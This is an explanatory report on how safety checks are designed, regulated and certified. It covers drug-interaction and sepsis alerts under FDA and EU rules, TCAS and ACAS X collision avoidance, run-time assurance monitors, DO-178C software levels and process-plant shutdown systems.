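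| Criterion | Drug-interaction alert | Sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Meets it: the alert reads the order and the patient's drug list | Meets it with occasional vital signs, fails with hourly heart and oxygen readings |
| Medical information | Meets it | Same answer as above |
| Recommendations to a professional | Meets it if the prescriber remains free to decide | Fails: the alarm points to one specific diagnosis |
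| Basis open to review | Meets it if the prescriber can see the rule, its source and the patient's facts | Fails: the clinician has too little time |
| Result | Not a device | Device |

FDA lists both products among its examples, the interaction alert as excluded from regulation and the sepsis alarm as regulated. The alert must draw on current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources, so a hospital that does not keep its rules current weakens its claim to the exclusion. The maker of the sepsis alarm cannot avoid regulation by explaining the alarm better, because the clinician would have no time to read the explanation.

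The table assumes that the interaction alert is advisory. The agency's examples are all notifications that don't stop an order. A check that blocks an order is much harder to reconcile with the rule against directing a professional's judgement. Its developer could argue that only one option was clinically appropriate, as with isotretinoin in pregnancy, but that argument would be weak for warfarin with TMP/Sulfa.

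None of the four criteria sets a minimum for accuracy. The invented hospital's rule, whose alarms are mostly false, could meet all four if its developer disclosed how it worked and how poorly it performed. A product can therefore fall outside the device rules without the agency having judged it safe, and a hospital should not treat "not a device" as a form of approval.

Doctronic's software would be hard to fit into the exclusion once it renews prescriptions without a doctor's prior approval, because it would no longer be making a recommendation to a professional. Covington lists AI-generated prescription renewals among the products that the agency has not yet addressed directly. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA, 2026) has been clearer on a similar point. Its guidance on software that records and summarises consultations states that a product is a device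 if it places orders without a clinician's review, but not if it only drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to check.

### Risk management and software development

If a checker is a medical device, its maker will usually follow two international standards, ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 62304 on the software life cycle. US and European regulators accept them as a way of meeting legal requirements, although neither is a law.

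ISO 14971 requires the maker to look for ways in which the product could hurt someone, including through foreseeable misuse. For example, the warfarin rule could stop working because the pharmacy's database has given the drug a new code. The maker estimates how likely this fault is to harm a patient and how severe the harm would be, then compares the result with limits it set beforehand. If the risk is too high, the maker has to reduce it, preferably with a safer design, then with a protective measure, and only then with a warning or training. So the maker should not just tell hospitals to watch for new codes if it could design the software to reject a database update that leaves a rule without a matching drug.

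The maker then has to verify that the remedy works and does not create a new danger. Software that refused every order with an unfamiliar code would prevent some bleeds, but it might also delay urgent drugs. After the product goes on sale, the maker must keep collecting reports of problems and revise the analysis accordingly. It keeps all this in a file that links each hazard to its remedy and to the evidence that the remedy works. The standard does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so an assessor has to examine the limits the maker chose as well as its calculations.

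IEC 62304 covers how the maker writes and maintains the software. It has three safety classes, and the higher the class, the more the maker has to document and test. Software is in class A if a failure cannot lead to injury, B if it can lead to non-serious injury, and C if it can lead to death or serious injury. An interaction checker could well be in class C, unless something outside the software, such as a pharmacist's review, reduces the risk.

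In the warfarin example, the maker would need a written requirement that the rule fire for every product containing warfarin, a test of that requirement, and a record of which version passed. It would also need a procedure for investigating faults and controlling changes. For components not developed under the standard, it must specify what it needs from them and track their known faults. An investigator can use these records to determine what a given version should have done, if the hospital noted which version was running. The records cannot show that the alert improves care, because a team can follow all of these steps and still build a useless rule.

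### Approving changes in advance

A substantial change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. That process is poorly suited to a sepsis alarm that its maker wants to retrain every few months, so the agency accepts a predetermined change control plan, submitted with the device. In the plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks.

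For the sepsis alarm, the plan might allow retraining on new patients from the same kinds of hospitals. It could require the new version to detect at least as many cases as the old one on data kept out of training, without raising more false alarms. If the new version passed, the maker could release it without returning to the agency. Extending the alarm to newborns, whom the plan did not mention, would require a new review. Utah's agreement with Doctronic has no such plan.

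These plans assume that the maker controls the changes, which is less certain when a product relies on another company's language model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, to gather views on risk, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). According to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the maker's own version of it. It also raises the idea of a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on the training of doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Scrutiny would increase with a product's clinical importance and its autonomy. Makers do not have to follow any of these ideas yet.

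### European device law and the AI Act

European device law has no equivalent of the American review criterion. The EU's Court of Justice has held that software can be a medical device if it checks a patient's data for drug interactions, so a drug-interaction alert that is unregulated in the US may well be a device in Europe. Most decision support software also falls into a risk class that requires an independent assessor, known as a notified body, to examine it before sale.

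The AI Act adds to these rules. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess it. The maker then has further duties on matters such as training data, automatic logs, human oversight and accuracy. It can combine the paperwork for both sets of requirements and have the notified body assess them together. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, so for now most of the requirements in force come from device law.

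The Act does not count software as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote. It therefore covers a language model that reviews prescriptions but not a fixed table of drug interactions. Many products will combine the two, for example by using a table to detect an interaction and a language model to explain it. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that the trade association MedTech Europe fears legal uncertainty for such devices and has told the European Commission so. The Commission had been consulting on guidelines about which systems are high-risk.

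### Safety cases for pumps and hospital software

A risk file can list hundreds of hazards and still leave a reader unsure why the product as a whole is safe enough. The FDA tried to address this in earlier guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient at a set rate. After many recalls and reports of harm, some due to software faults and confusing controls, the agency asked manufacturers to submit an assurance case, another name for a safety case.

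The pump's maker might claim that a nurse who types 100 instead of 10 will not give a patient an overdose. It could argue that the pump stores a maximum rate for each drug and will not run faster, and support this with evidence including tests of the limits and trials with nurses. A reviewer can then ask what happens if the nurse selects the wrong drug, a question that might never come up in a long table of hazards. The request covered only pumps, so the maker of a drug-interaction alert that is not a device does not have to submit anything similar.

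In England, two standards have been in place since 2009, DCB0129 for makers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists clinical decision support among the systems they cover. Each maker must appoint a clinical safety officer, manage the risks and keep documents showing that it has done so.

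The hazard log is the central document. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires a supplier's log to record how each hazard was detected, evaluated, mitigated and monitored, with version control or timestamps so that a reader can trace every update. The supplier must also provide a clinical safety case report, which explains why the product is safe enough to use. A specification can have a safety case report too. NHS's *An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report* describes a report and hazard log for an interface that connects decision-support systems, and the findings influenced the interface's design.

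Separate standards for makers and users make sense because some hazards exist only where people use the software. The maker of the warfarin alert can foresee a mismatched code, but only the hospital knows that nobody answers the pharmacy telephone after midnight, which would leave one way around the alert instead of two.

NHS England calls the standards mandatory, but health bodies are legally required only to "have regard" to the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since changed the duty to "must comply" and extended it to IT suppliers, and NHS England expects future versions to use these powers.

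NHS England is preparing to revise the standards. It held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025, and all of them wanted to keep the requirements mandatory. They also thought the standards did not adequately cover AI or monitoring after installation, and that enforcement was insufficient. Many supported stricter rules for riskier products. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, and NHS England plans to publish a response before it revises the standards.

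### Whether clinicians review what they can review

A developer can meet the American review criterion without showing that any clinician has reviewed a recommendation. FDA concentrates on what the software and its labelling contain, and says only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in "some cases". A product could provide every study and every patient fact behind a link that nobody opens. This is a concern because the Boston prescribers promised monitoring that never appeared in the charts.

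The best reply is that Congress wrote the criterion for software "intended for the purpose of enabling" review, so an agency that demanded proof of actual review would be adding a condition. According to Covington, critics of the 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, had already accused the agency of adding conditions that were not in the law. This legal argument is strong, but it gives a hospital no reason to believe that its doctors look at the evidence.

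The agency can also reply that it does consider behaviour when it excludes urgent decisions. It cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions, which can lead people to follow bad advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, from another law firm, Cooley, objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency supports its concern with a single article, published in 2004 by an aeronautics institute. That is thin support for a rule that covers so many products, but the objection does not show that doctors in a hurry check what the software tells them.

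A hospital could test whether the explanations help doctors catch the software's errors. It could give doctors simulated cases in which some of the recommendations are wrong, and count how many they catch with and without the explanation on the screen. If the numbers were the same, the explanation would meet the legal requirement without helping patients.

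## Aviation: collision avoidance, run-time monitors and their certification

Airliners carry equipment that warns the pilots when another aircraft is on course to hit them and tells them whether to climb or descend. The pilots may have half a minute before the aircraft meet. Unlike clinicians, whom FDA expects to review the basis of the advice they receive, pilots have no time to do this, and under the rules they should not try. Aviation authorities have instead settled most questions in advance, including whether pilots should follow the equipment or an air traffic controller when the two disagree.

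### How TCAS detects a threat

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, calls this equipment an airborne collision avoidance system, or ACAS. The most common version is TCAS II. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), at least 25,000 aircraft carry it. (EUROCONTROL coordinates air traffic across Europe.)

About once a second, TCAS sends a radio signal to nearby aircraft, and their transponders reply with their altitude. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the change in distance between replies gives the closing speed. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Brazil without a TCAS warning, because the transponder on one had stopped working without its crew's knowledge. All 154 people on the other aircraft died. Drug checkers have a similar limitation, since they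 raise no alert about ibuprofen that isn't on the patient's list.

TCAS then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest to each other. In the simplest form, it divides the distance between them by their closing speed. A threshold in seconds gives pilots the same time to react to any aircraft, whereas a threshold in miles would give them less time to react to a fast jet than to a slow propeller plane.

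Simple division works badly when two aircraft drift together slowly. If they are one nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots, they have three minutes left, but a small turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore shortens the distance before it divides:

τ = (r − D²/r) / v

Here r is the distance, v is the closing speed and D is a safety distance, which is 1.1 nautical miles for the more serious alert above 20,000 feet. For the slow pair, the numerator is negative, so TCAS treats them as already close. The correction makes little difference for aircraft that are far apart.

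Aircraft routinely cross 1,000 feet above one another, so TCAS also checks whether two aircraft are close in altitude or soon will be. This check produces many unnecessary alerts because TCAS receives no data from the autopilot. If an airliner is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS projects the climb past that level and may issue an alert, even though the autopilot is about to stop the climb. According to EUROCONTROL, most alerts that call for a manoeuvre occur in the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off.

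### A collision course at 900 knots

TCAS gives two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory tells the pilots to get ready and look for the other aircraft, but not to manoeuvre. A resolution advisory gives them an instruction, such as to climb, descend or level off. Resolution advisories never tell pilots to turn, because TCAS doesn't measure direction accurately enough.

Suppose two airliners are flying straight at each other at 35,000 feet, each at 450 knots. When they are 8 nautical miles apart, they are 32 seconds from collision (8/900 of an hour). At that altitude TCAS issues a traffic advisory 48 seconds before the aircraft would meet and a resolution advisory 35 seconds before, so the pilots have already had the resolution advisory for three seconds.

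At 15,000 feet, the thresholds are 45 and 30 seconds. The same two aircraft would get only a traffic advisory at 8 nautical miles, and the resolution advisory would follow about two seconds later. Shorter thresholds at lower altitudes limit unnecessary alarms but leave pilots less time.

The designers assume that a pilot begins to respond within five seconds and then accelerates up or down at a quarter of g until the aircraft is climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute. For the pair at 35,000 feet, this gives the following timeline. (It leaves out the correction with D, which brings each alert forward by less than a second.)

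| Time left | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 48 seconds | 12 nautical miles | Traffic advisory |
| 35 seconds | 8.75 nautical miles | Resolution advisory |
| 30 seconds | 7.5 nautical miles | The pilot starts to climb |
| 27 seconds | 6.75 nautical miles | The aircraft reaches 1,500 feet a minute |
| 0 seconds | 0 | The aircraft pass, one about 710 feet higher than before |

TCAS is designed to provide at least 600 feet of vertical separation at this altitude, so one aircraft can avoid the collision alone. But each second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet, and a pilot who waits ten seconds instead of five ends up just short of 600 feet. TCAS repeats its calculation every second, and it can call for a steeper climb or reverse the direction if the first advisory isn't working.

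If both aircraft have TCAS, their units must not choose the same direction. The unit that detects the threat first projects a climb and a descent, usually picks the one that gives more separation, and transmits its choice. The other unit must then pick the opposite. If both choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the unit on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. EUROCONTROL calls the word "coordination" misleading here, because each unit only transmits its intended direction. The units don't exchange reasons for their choices, which is an advantage with so little time left.

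A resolution advisory is an advisory check because the pilot can ignore it, but the rules require pilots to follow it unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

### Conflicting instructions at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo aircraft, both with TCAS, approached each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended until they collided, killing everyone on board.

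Either the controller's plan or the TCAS plan might have worked on its own. Under the controller's plan, one aircraft would have descended while the other stayed level. But the controller did not know what TCAS had announced, and the Russian crew had no time to find out which instruction was better.

In *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures*, a letter dated 30 August 2002, ICAO asked governments to make sure that national and airline documents stressed the importance of following a resolution advisory, and of not manoeuvring against it even if a controller gives conflicting instructions. ICAO wrote the letter after the publication of an accident investigation. The German investigation of Überlingen came out only in 2004, so this must have been an earlier one, and investigators had evidently met the problem before.

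TCAS should come first because it updates every second, while a controller's radar takes 4 to 10 seconds, and because it has already sent its choice of manoeuvre to the other aircraft. The controller may not know about a resolution advisory until a pilot reports it. But some radars can show a controller an aircraft that has no working transponder, which TCAS would miss, so a fixed rule of following TCAS will sometimes be wrong. Even so, crews who stopped to weigh the two instructions would probably lose more than they gained.

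The collision also exposed a weakness in the TCAS software, which did not reverse either advisory as the two aircraft descended together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists better reversals in such "vertical chase" situations among the improvements in the current version, 7.1.

Some other warnings take priority over TCAS. If the ground-proximity warning system sounds an alarm, TCAS withdraws any resolution advisory. This is sensible because an aircraft descending to avoid another could hit the ground. But the priority is fixed, and TCAS cannot check whether the ground alarm is correct. EUROCONTROL warns that false satellite-navigation signals can set off a ground alarm at cruising altitude, and TCAS then gives no resolution advisories until ten seconds after the alarm stops.

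### How often pilots follow the advice

The rule to follow TCAS works only if pilots obey it. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* reports on radar data from nine million flight hours. Pilots followed only 38% of resolution advisories, and in 58% of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint notice from the international associations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA), puts the share who flew in the opposite direction at 34%.

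Slow responses may explain some of this. The full report, *The Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), includes measurements at 8 and 12 seconds after the advisory. A pilot who responds exactly as the designers assume needs about 8 seconds to reach the required vertical speed, so one who is slightly late could fail the earlier measurement. Compliance was markedly better at 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. Slowness also cannot explain why a pilot would descend when told to climb.

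*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* did not examine the pilots' reasons, but EUROCONTROL's guide mentions several from experience: pilots misread the display, give priority to the controller's instructions, or see an aircraft and decide for themselves how to avoid it. As with overridden drug alerts, some of these decisions may have been harmless or even right. But a pilot who sees an aircraft can't be sure that it is the one TCAS has detected, and a pilot who ignores an advisory also limits what TCAS on the other aircraft can do.

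It is unclear how much danger this causes. EUROCONTROL told FlightGlobal that its study was "not well placed" to measure the effect on safety. The study found cases in which the aircraft passed much closer because the pilot had not responded correctly, but too few to draw statistically significant conclusions.

Pilots followed more than 40% of advisories incorrectly, according to a EUROCONTROL study cited by Airbus. One remedy is to let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre. Airbus offers this function, and about a third of its A330 and A320-family aircraft had it switched on in September 2021. Airlines can also monitor their pilots' compliance, and the airline association IATA planned to add measures of compliance to its data dashboard in 2025.

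### From hand-written rules to a computed table

Engineers wrote the rules of TCAS II by hand. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that a computer calculates before the system flies. Europe approved ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in March 2025.

To make the table, the designers first build a statistical model of how aircraft move. They then assign a penalty to each bad outcome, very high for a collision and much lower for an unnecessary alert. The computer starts from the moment of closest approach and works backwards, calculating the expected penalty of each possible action in each situation. A situation consists of the time left, the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft and any advisory already in force.

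Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 100 (the numbers are invented). In one situation, the chance of a collision is 2% without an alert and 0.1% if the system tells the pilot to climb. The expected penalty is 200 points without the alert and 110 with it (100 for the alert plus 10 for the remaining collision risk), so the system issues the alert. If the chance of a collision without an alert were only 0.5%, the expected penalty without one would be 50 points, and the system would not issue one.

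In flight, the system estimates its situation, allowing for measurement errors. It looks up the penalty for each action, adds others that depend on factors such as height above the ground, and picks the action with the lowest total. The designers must still decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept for each avoided collision, but they now express much of that judgement in a list of penalties.

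TCAS II and ACAS Xa are both deterministic, so an investigator who has the software version and the inputs can reproduce any advisory. The investigator can also name the threshold that the other aircraft crossed to trigger a TCAS II advisory, but for ACAS Xa finds only that one action had a lower cost than another, and has to go back to the model and the costs to find out why.

Researchers compare such systems by their risk ratio, which is the risk of a collision when the system is in use, including any collisions it causes, divided by the risk without it. A European study estimated the ratio for TCAS II at 4.9%, but this figure comes from simulations and covers only the collision avoidance logic, not sensor faults.

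In the same European simulations, ACAS Xa was 16–24% safer than TCAS II when pilots followed their advisories and about 47% safer when one pilot did not. It also issued about 60% fewer resolution advisories. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* gives a similar estimate of about 20% fewer near-collisions. The 47% figure may be the most useful, because pilots often fail to follow advisories.

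An airline that looked only at the average would miss cases where ACAS Xa did not do better. TCAS II was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had collision avoidance. ACAS Xa also issued a resolution advisory in only 85% of very close encounters, compared with 97% for TCAS II. The encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft that were converging very slowly, and the simulations found no harm to safety.

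### What the proofs about ACAS X cover

A simulation tries out a sample of encounters, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every encounter that fits its assumptions. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) sets out a safety theorem about a simplified model of ACAS X. With one symbol shortened, it reads:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L is the condition that the current advisory will keep the aircraft apart without any further advisory. The theorem assumes that L and some basic facts (init) hold at the start. In each cycle of the model, the system either issues a new advisory, which must pass the test L, or keeps the old one (skip). The pilot accelerates as advised (acc), and the aircraft move (motion). The asterisk means the cycle can repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that the final condition, no collision (nocol), holds after every possible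 run.

The proof holds for any source of advisories, provided that each advisory passes the test. The researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Johns Hopkins universities who first proved the theorem compared it with the version of ACAS X then in development, and found situations in which the table's advice conflicted with the theorem. The aircraft would not necessarily have collided in these situations, because a later advisory might have kept them apart. But the conflicts gave the developers specific cases to examine, which an average over simulations would not have provided.

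The proofs also assume that the pilot reacts within a time limit, but many European pilots respond late or the wrong way. The early proofs assumed that the other aircraft keeps a constant speed and direction, which was not true at Überlingen. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops this assumption and treats the encounter as a game between two pilots whose manoeuvres may interfere with each other.

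### Run-time assurance

The theorem suggests a general way to use software that is too complicated to verify. Engineers can let the software propose actions if a simple, verified component tests each one and steps in when necessary. They call this run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) introduces the designs.

A typical design has a complex controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The complex controller normally flies the aircraft. The monitor checks whether the backup could still bring the aircraft to safety, and hands control to the backup just before that becomes impossible.

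Suppose a trained neural network is flying a drone at 20 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted area, and the backup controller can only brake, at 4 metres per second squared. Braking takes 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the monitor needs half a second to react, the drone covers another 10 metres, and an allowance for wind and position errors might add 10 more. The monitor must therefore take over by the time the drone is 70 metres from the edge. It can leave the network in control at 100 metres, however strangely the drone is flying, but if it waits until 60 metres, it may be too late to keep the drone inside the area.

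The developer then has to show that the monitor, the switch and the brakes work, but not that the network always flies well. This is a much simpler task, but still easy to get wrong. If the monitor and the network rely on the same satellite receiver, one false position could cause errors in both. The backup also has to work from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, including with a low battery or in a strong tailwind.

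ASTM International's standard F3269 describes this approach. Its title changed from covering only unmanned aircraft in the 2017 edition to covering aircraft systems in general in the 2021 edition.

Instead of handing over control suddenly, the monitor can adjust each command by the smallest amount that keeps the aircraft safe, using what control engineers call a barrier function. For the drone, this function could be its distance from the edge minus the 70 metres it needs, which must never fall below zero. The smaller the value, the more slowly the monitor lets it shrink, so the drone slows gradually as it approaches the limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies barrier functions to the VISTA F-16, a fighter jet that researchers use for flight tests.

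Run-time assurance requires sensors that can measure the danger and a safe backup. Many medical decisions have no safe backup, because withholding a drug can also put the patient at risk, as in the Pennsylvania trial.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Run-time assurance is better suited to preventing crashes into the ground, because the danger is measurable and pulling up is nearly always safe. The US Air Force's F-16s have such a system, Auto GCAS. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system takes control, flies the recovery and returns control to the pilot.

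The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) waits until nearly the last moment to intervene because fighter pilots fly low on purpose. If it intervened earlier, it would interrupt normal flying, and pilots would switch it off. The timing problem is harder for TCAS because it has to leave time for a person to react.

The Air Force credits Auto GCAS with saving several pilots, including a student who had passed out during a hard turn. Such claims are more convincing than most claims about prevented harm because flight data show where the aircraft was heading, how little time was left and whether the pilot was responding. A hospital can rarely show so clearly that a patient would have bled without an alert. But a count of saves leaves out crashes the system failed to prevent and unnecessary recoveries, so it can't replace a safety assessment.

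*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists requirements from another ground-collision avoidance project. The software may take control from the pilot only when preset criteria are met, for example that impact is imminent, the pilot has not responded and the safety policy permits it. Certain pilot actions must block the takeover. If a fault could make the system unsafe, it must switch to a defined safe state, alert the crew and log the fault.

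### How reliable the equipment must be

Aviation authorities set the required reliability according to how severe the worst effect of a failure would be. For large airliners, European and American guidance uses roughly the following targets. The last column gives the matching level in DO-178C, the standard for developing aircraft software. These levels are an example of integrity levels, which set how reliable a safety function must be or how rigorously its developers must work.

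| Worst effect of a failure | Target, per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Below 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous: a few deaths or serious injuries, or a large loss of safety margin | Below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | Below 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | Below 1 in 1,000 | D |
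| No effect on safety | None | E |

Nobody can show by testing that a system meets the strictest target, less than one failure in a billion hours. To be 95% confident of that, an operator would need about three billion hours without a failure. If all 25,000 aircraft with TCAS II flew 3,000 hours a year, this would take 40 years. Engineers can calculate a physical part's failure rate from its history and add spares in case it fails, but a software fault is a design error present in every copy. DO-178C therefore requires evidence about how the developers specified, wrote and tested the program, with more evidence at higher levels, and sets no failure rate for software.

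Much of this evidence is traceability. For example, one requirement is that the ground-collision system take control only if impact is imminent, the pilot has not responded and the policy permits it. The developers break this down into detailed software requirements and link each one to the code that implements it and to its tests. A reviewer can then check whether the requirement was tested, or trace a line of code back to the requirement that explains it. A line with no such requirement might do something that nobody intended.

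The level also determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. At level C, they must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. For the ground-collision requirement, this takes two tests, one where the system takes control and one where it does not. At level A, the developers must also show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. This takes at least four tests, one with all the conditions true and three with a different condition false each time. If a programmer had left out the check on the pilot's response, the two tests at level B might miss the error, but the four at level A would find it.

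As with IEC 62304 for medical software, none of this shows that the requirements are right. Software that met its requirements without error would still have failed to detect the aircraft over Brazil whose transponder had stopped working.

### The argument that European law requires

DO-178C applies to equipment on aircraft. Regulation (EU) 2017/373 has a broader requirement for air traffic control. Before a service provider changes its equipment, procedures or staff roles, it must assess the safety of the change. It is legally required to make a safety case, with a "complete, documented and valid argument" that its safety criteria are right and that the changed service will meet them and continue to do so.

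For example, controllers' screens in some countries show when a pilot receives a resolution advisory. An air traffic control provider in another country that wants to introduce this display might argue that controllers will no longer give instructions that contradict TCAS, because they will know immediately that the aircraft is about to climb.

The safety argument for showing collision avoidance advisories to controllers must cover messages that arrive late and pilots who stop reporting advisories because they assume the controller can see them. It cannot assume that an aircraft advised to climb will do so, because pilots often do not follow advisories. A controller who made that assumption might send a third aircraft into airspace that the first had not left. The provider would also have to monitor the display after introducing it, since controllers may come to rely on it more over time.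 ICAO has not published a procedure for these displays, so the provider could not rely on an international one.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS II Post-implementation Safety Case* (2011) applies a similar method to collision avoidance itself. It uses a structured argument and evidence to conclude that the equipment substantially reduces the risk of a mid-air collision. Europe had already required the equipment for years, so the safety case could draw on real flights but could not inform the decision to introduce the system.

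### Standards for machine learning

With machine learning, engineers can no longer trace each requirement to the code that implements it. A neural network that recognises runways may have millions of numerical weights, and nobody can identify which ones carry out a particular requirement. Tests that run every statement also prove little, because the same few lines of code process every image.

SAE International and EUROCAE, two organisations that write aviation standards, are preparing a joint standard for machine-learned systems, numbered ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a draft that requires evidence about the training data, the learning process and the model's measured performance. The first edition will cover only models that learn from labelled examples before use and do not change afterwards. Developers may not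 use it for functions above level C, so it offers no route to approval for a learned system whose failure could cause a crash. Large language models also seem to fall outside it, because their training usually includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The committee has left reinforcement learning for a second edition.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

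The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules at the same time. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of aviation authorities in September describes four levels of AI:

| Level | What the AI does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects or analyses information, with no direct user and no link to decisions | Sorting old maintenance records |
| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Suggesting airports to a crew that must divert |
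| 2 | Works with a person and may decide or act under that person's oversight | Flying an avoidance manoeuvre that the pilot can stop |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Flying a cargo aircraft with nobody on board |

These levels describe how people and the AI share the work, not how much harm a failure could do. Bad advice at level 1 could still bring down an aircraft if the crew followed it, so a developer needs to know both the AI level and the severity of a failure.

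On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a first proposal of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft of its wider guidance that extends to level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules and facts.

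Developers have started work before the rules are final. AVweb reports that EASA chose a cockpit system called FOR-DEC AI as a finalist in a competition in September. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says it will help crews compare options and trace its reasoning, and that the pilot will still make the decision. Until EASA's specifications and the joint standard are final, a company seeking approval for such a system will probably have to agree with the authority, case by case, on what evidence is enough.

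## Process control: safety shutdown systems and checks on operating decisions

Refineries, chemical works and other process plants can usually stop, unlike an airliner in flight. If the pressure in a vessel rises too far, closing the feed makes the plant safe but loses some production. Designers therefore rely heavily on blocking checks that act without the operator's approval, and they calculate how often each check may fail.

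### Four layers around one vessel

In a hypothetical plant, a pipe feeds gas into a vessel that normally runs at 10 bar and can safely hold 16 bar. Four layers of protection limit the pressure.

| Layer | Acts at | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control system | About 10 bar | Adjusts a control valve to keep the pressure steady | The control valve sticks open |
| Alarm and operator | 12 bar | An alarm sounds and the operator closes the feed | The operator is busy or has too little time |
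| Safety instrumented system | 14 bar | Closes a separate shutdown valve | The shutdown valve sticks after months without moving |
| Relief valve | 16 bar | A spring-loaded valve opens and lets gas out | Deposits block the valve |

The safety instrumented system has its own sensors, computer and valves, and acts only when the plant approaches a dangerous state. Each of its tasks, such as closing a particular valve when the pressure reaches 14 bar, is called a safety function. The relief valve contains no software, but the gas it releases may be toxic or flammable, so operators would much rather stop the plant at 14 bar than let the relief valve open.

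In the terms used for hospital software, the alarm is an advisory check and the shutdown is a blocking check. But the shutdown system checks the pressure, not anyone's decision, so it responds the same way whether a stuck valve, a software fault or an operator's mistake caused the rise.

### From sensor to valve

A pressure sensor on the vessel sends a current of 4 milliamps at zero pressure and 20 milliamps at 20 bar. At 14 bar the current is 15.2 milliamps. The scale starts at 4 so that a cut wire, which carries no current, cannot be mistaken for zero pressure.

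The safety computer compares the current with its limit many times a second. When the current reaches 15.2 milliamps, the computer cuts the power to a small electric valve. This releases the compressed air holding the shutdown valve open, and a spring closes it. The shutdown valve stays closed until a person resets it.

A power cut or an air leak would also close the shutdown valve. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, which takes its definitions from the international standards, calls this a safe failure. The failure stops production unnecessarily, but people remain protected and everyone notices it.

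A safety shutdown system can fail without any visible sign. A pressure sensor may freeze at 10 bar, or the shutdown valve may rust in the open position, and nothing looks wrong because the sensor should read 10 bar and the valve should be open during normal operation. Engineers call these dangerous undetected failures, and a plant finds them either by testing or when it needs to shut down.

The layers also need enough time to act. Suppose a stuck control valve raises the pressure by 1 bar every 20 seconds. An operator has only 40 seconds between the alarm at 12 bar and the shutdown at 14 bar, and may spend most of that time working out which alarm is sounding. The shutdown valve has another 40 seconds before the pressure reaches 16 bar, which is plenty if it closes in 10 seconds.

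### How often the shutdown may fail

The company's target is that the vessel bursts at most 5 times in a million years, or 0.000005 times a year. From experience, it expects the control valve to stick open about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. The relief valve fails to open once in 100 demands. Without a shutdown function, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. To meet the target, the shutdown function can fail on at most 0.000005 / 0.001 = 0.5% of demands.

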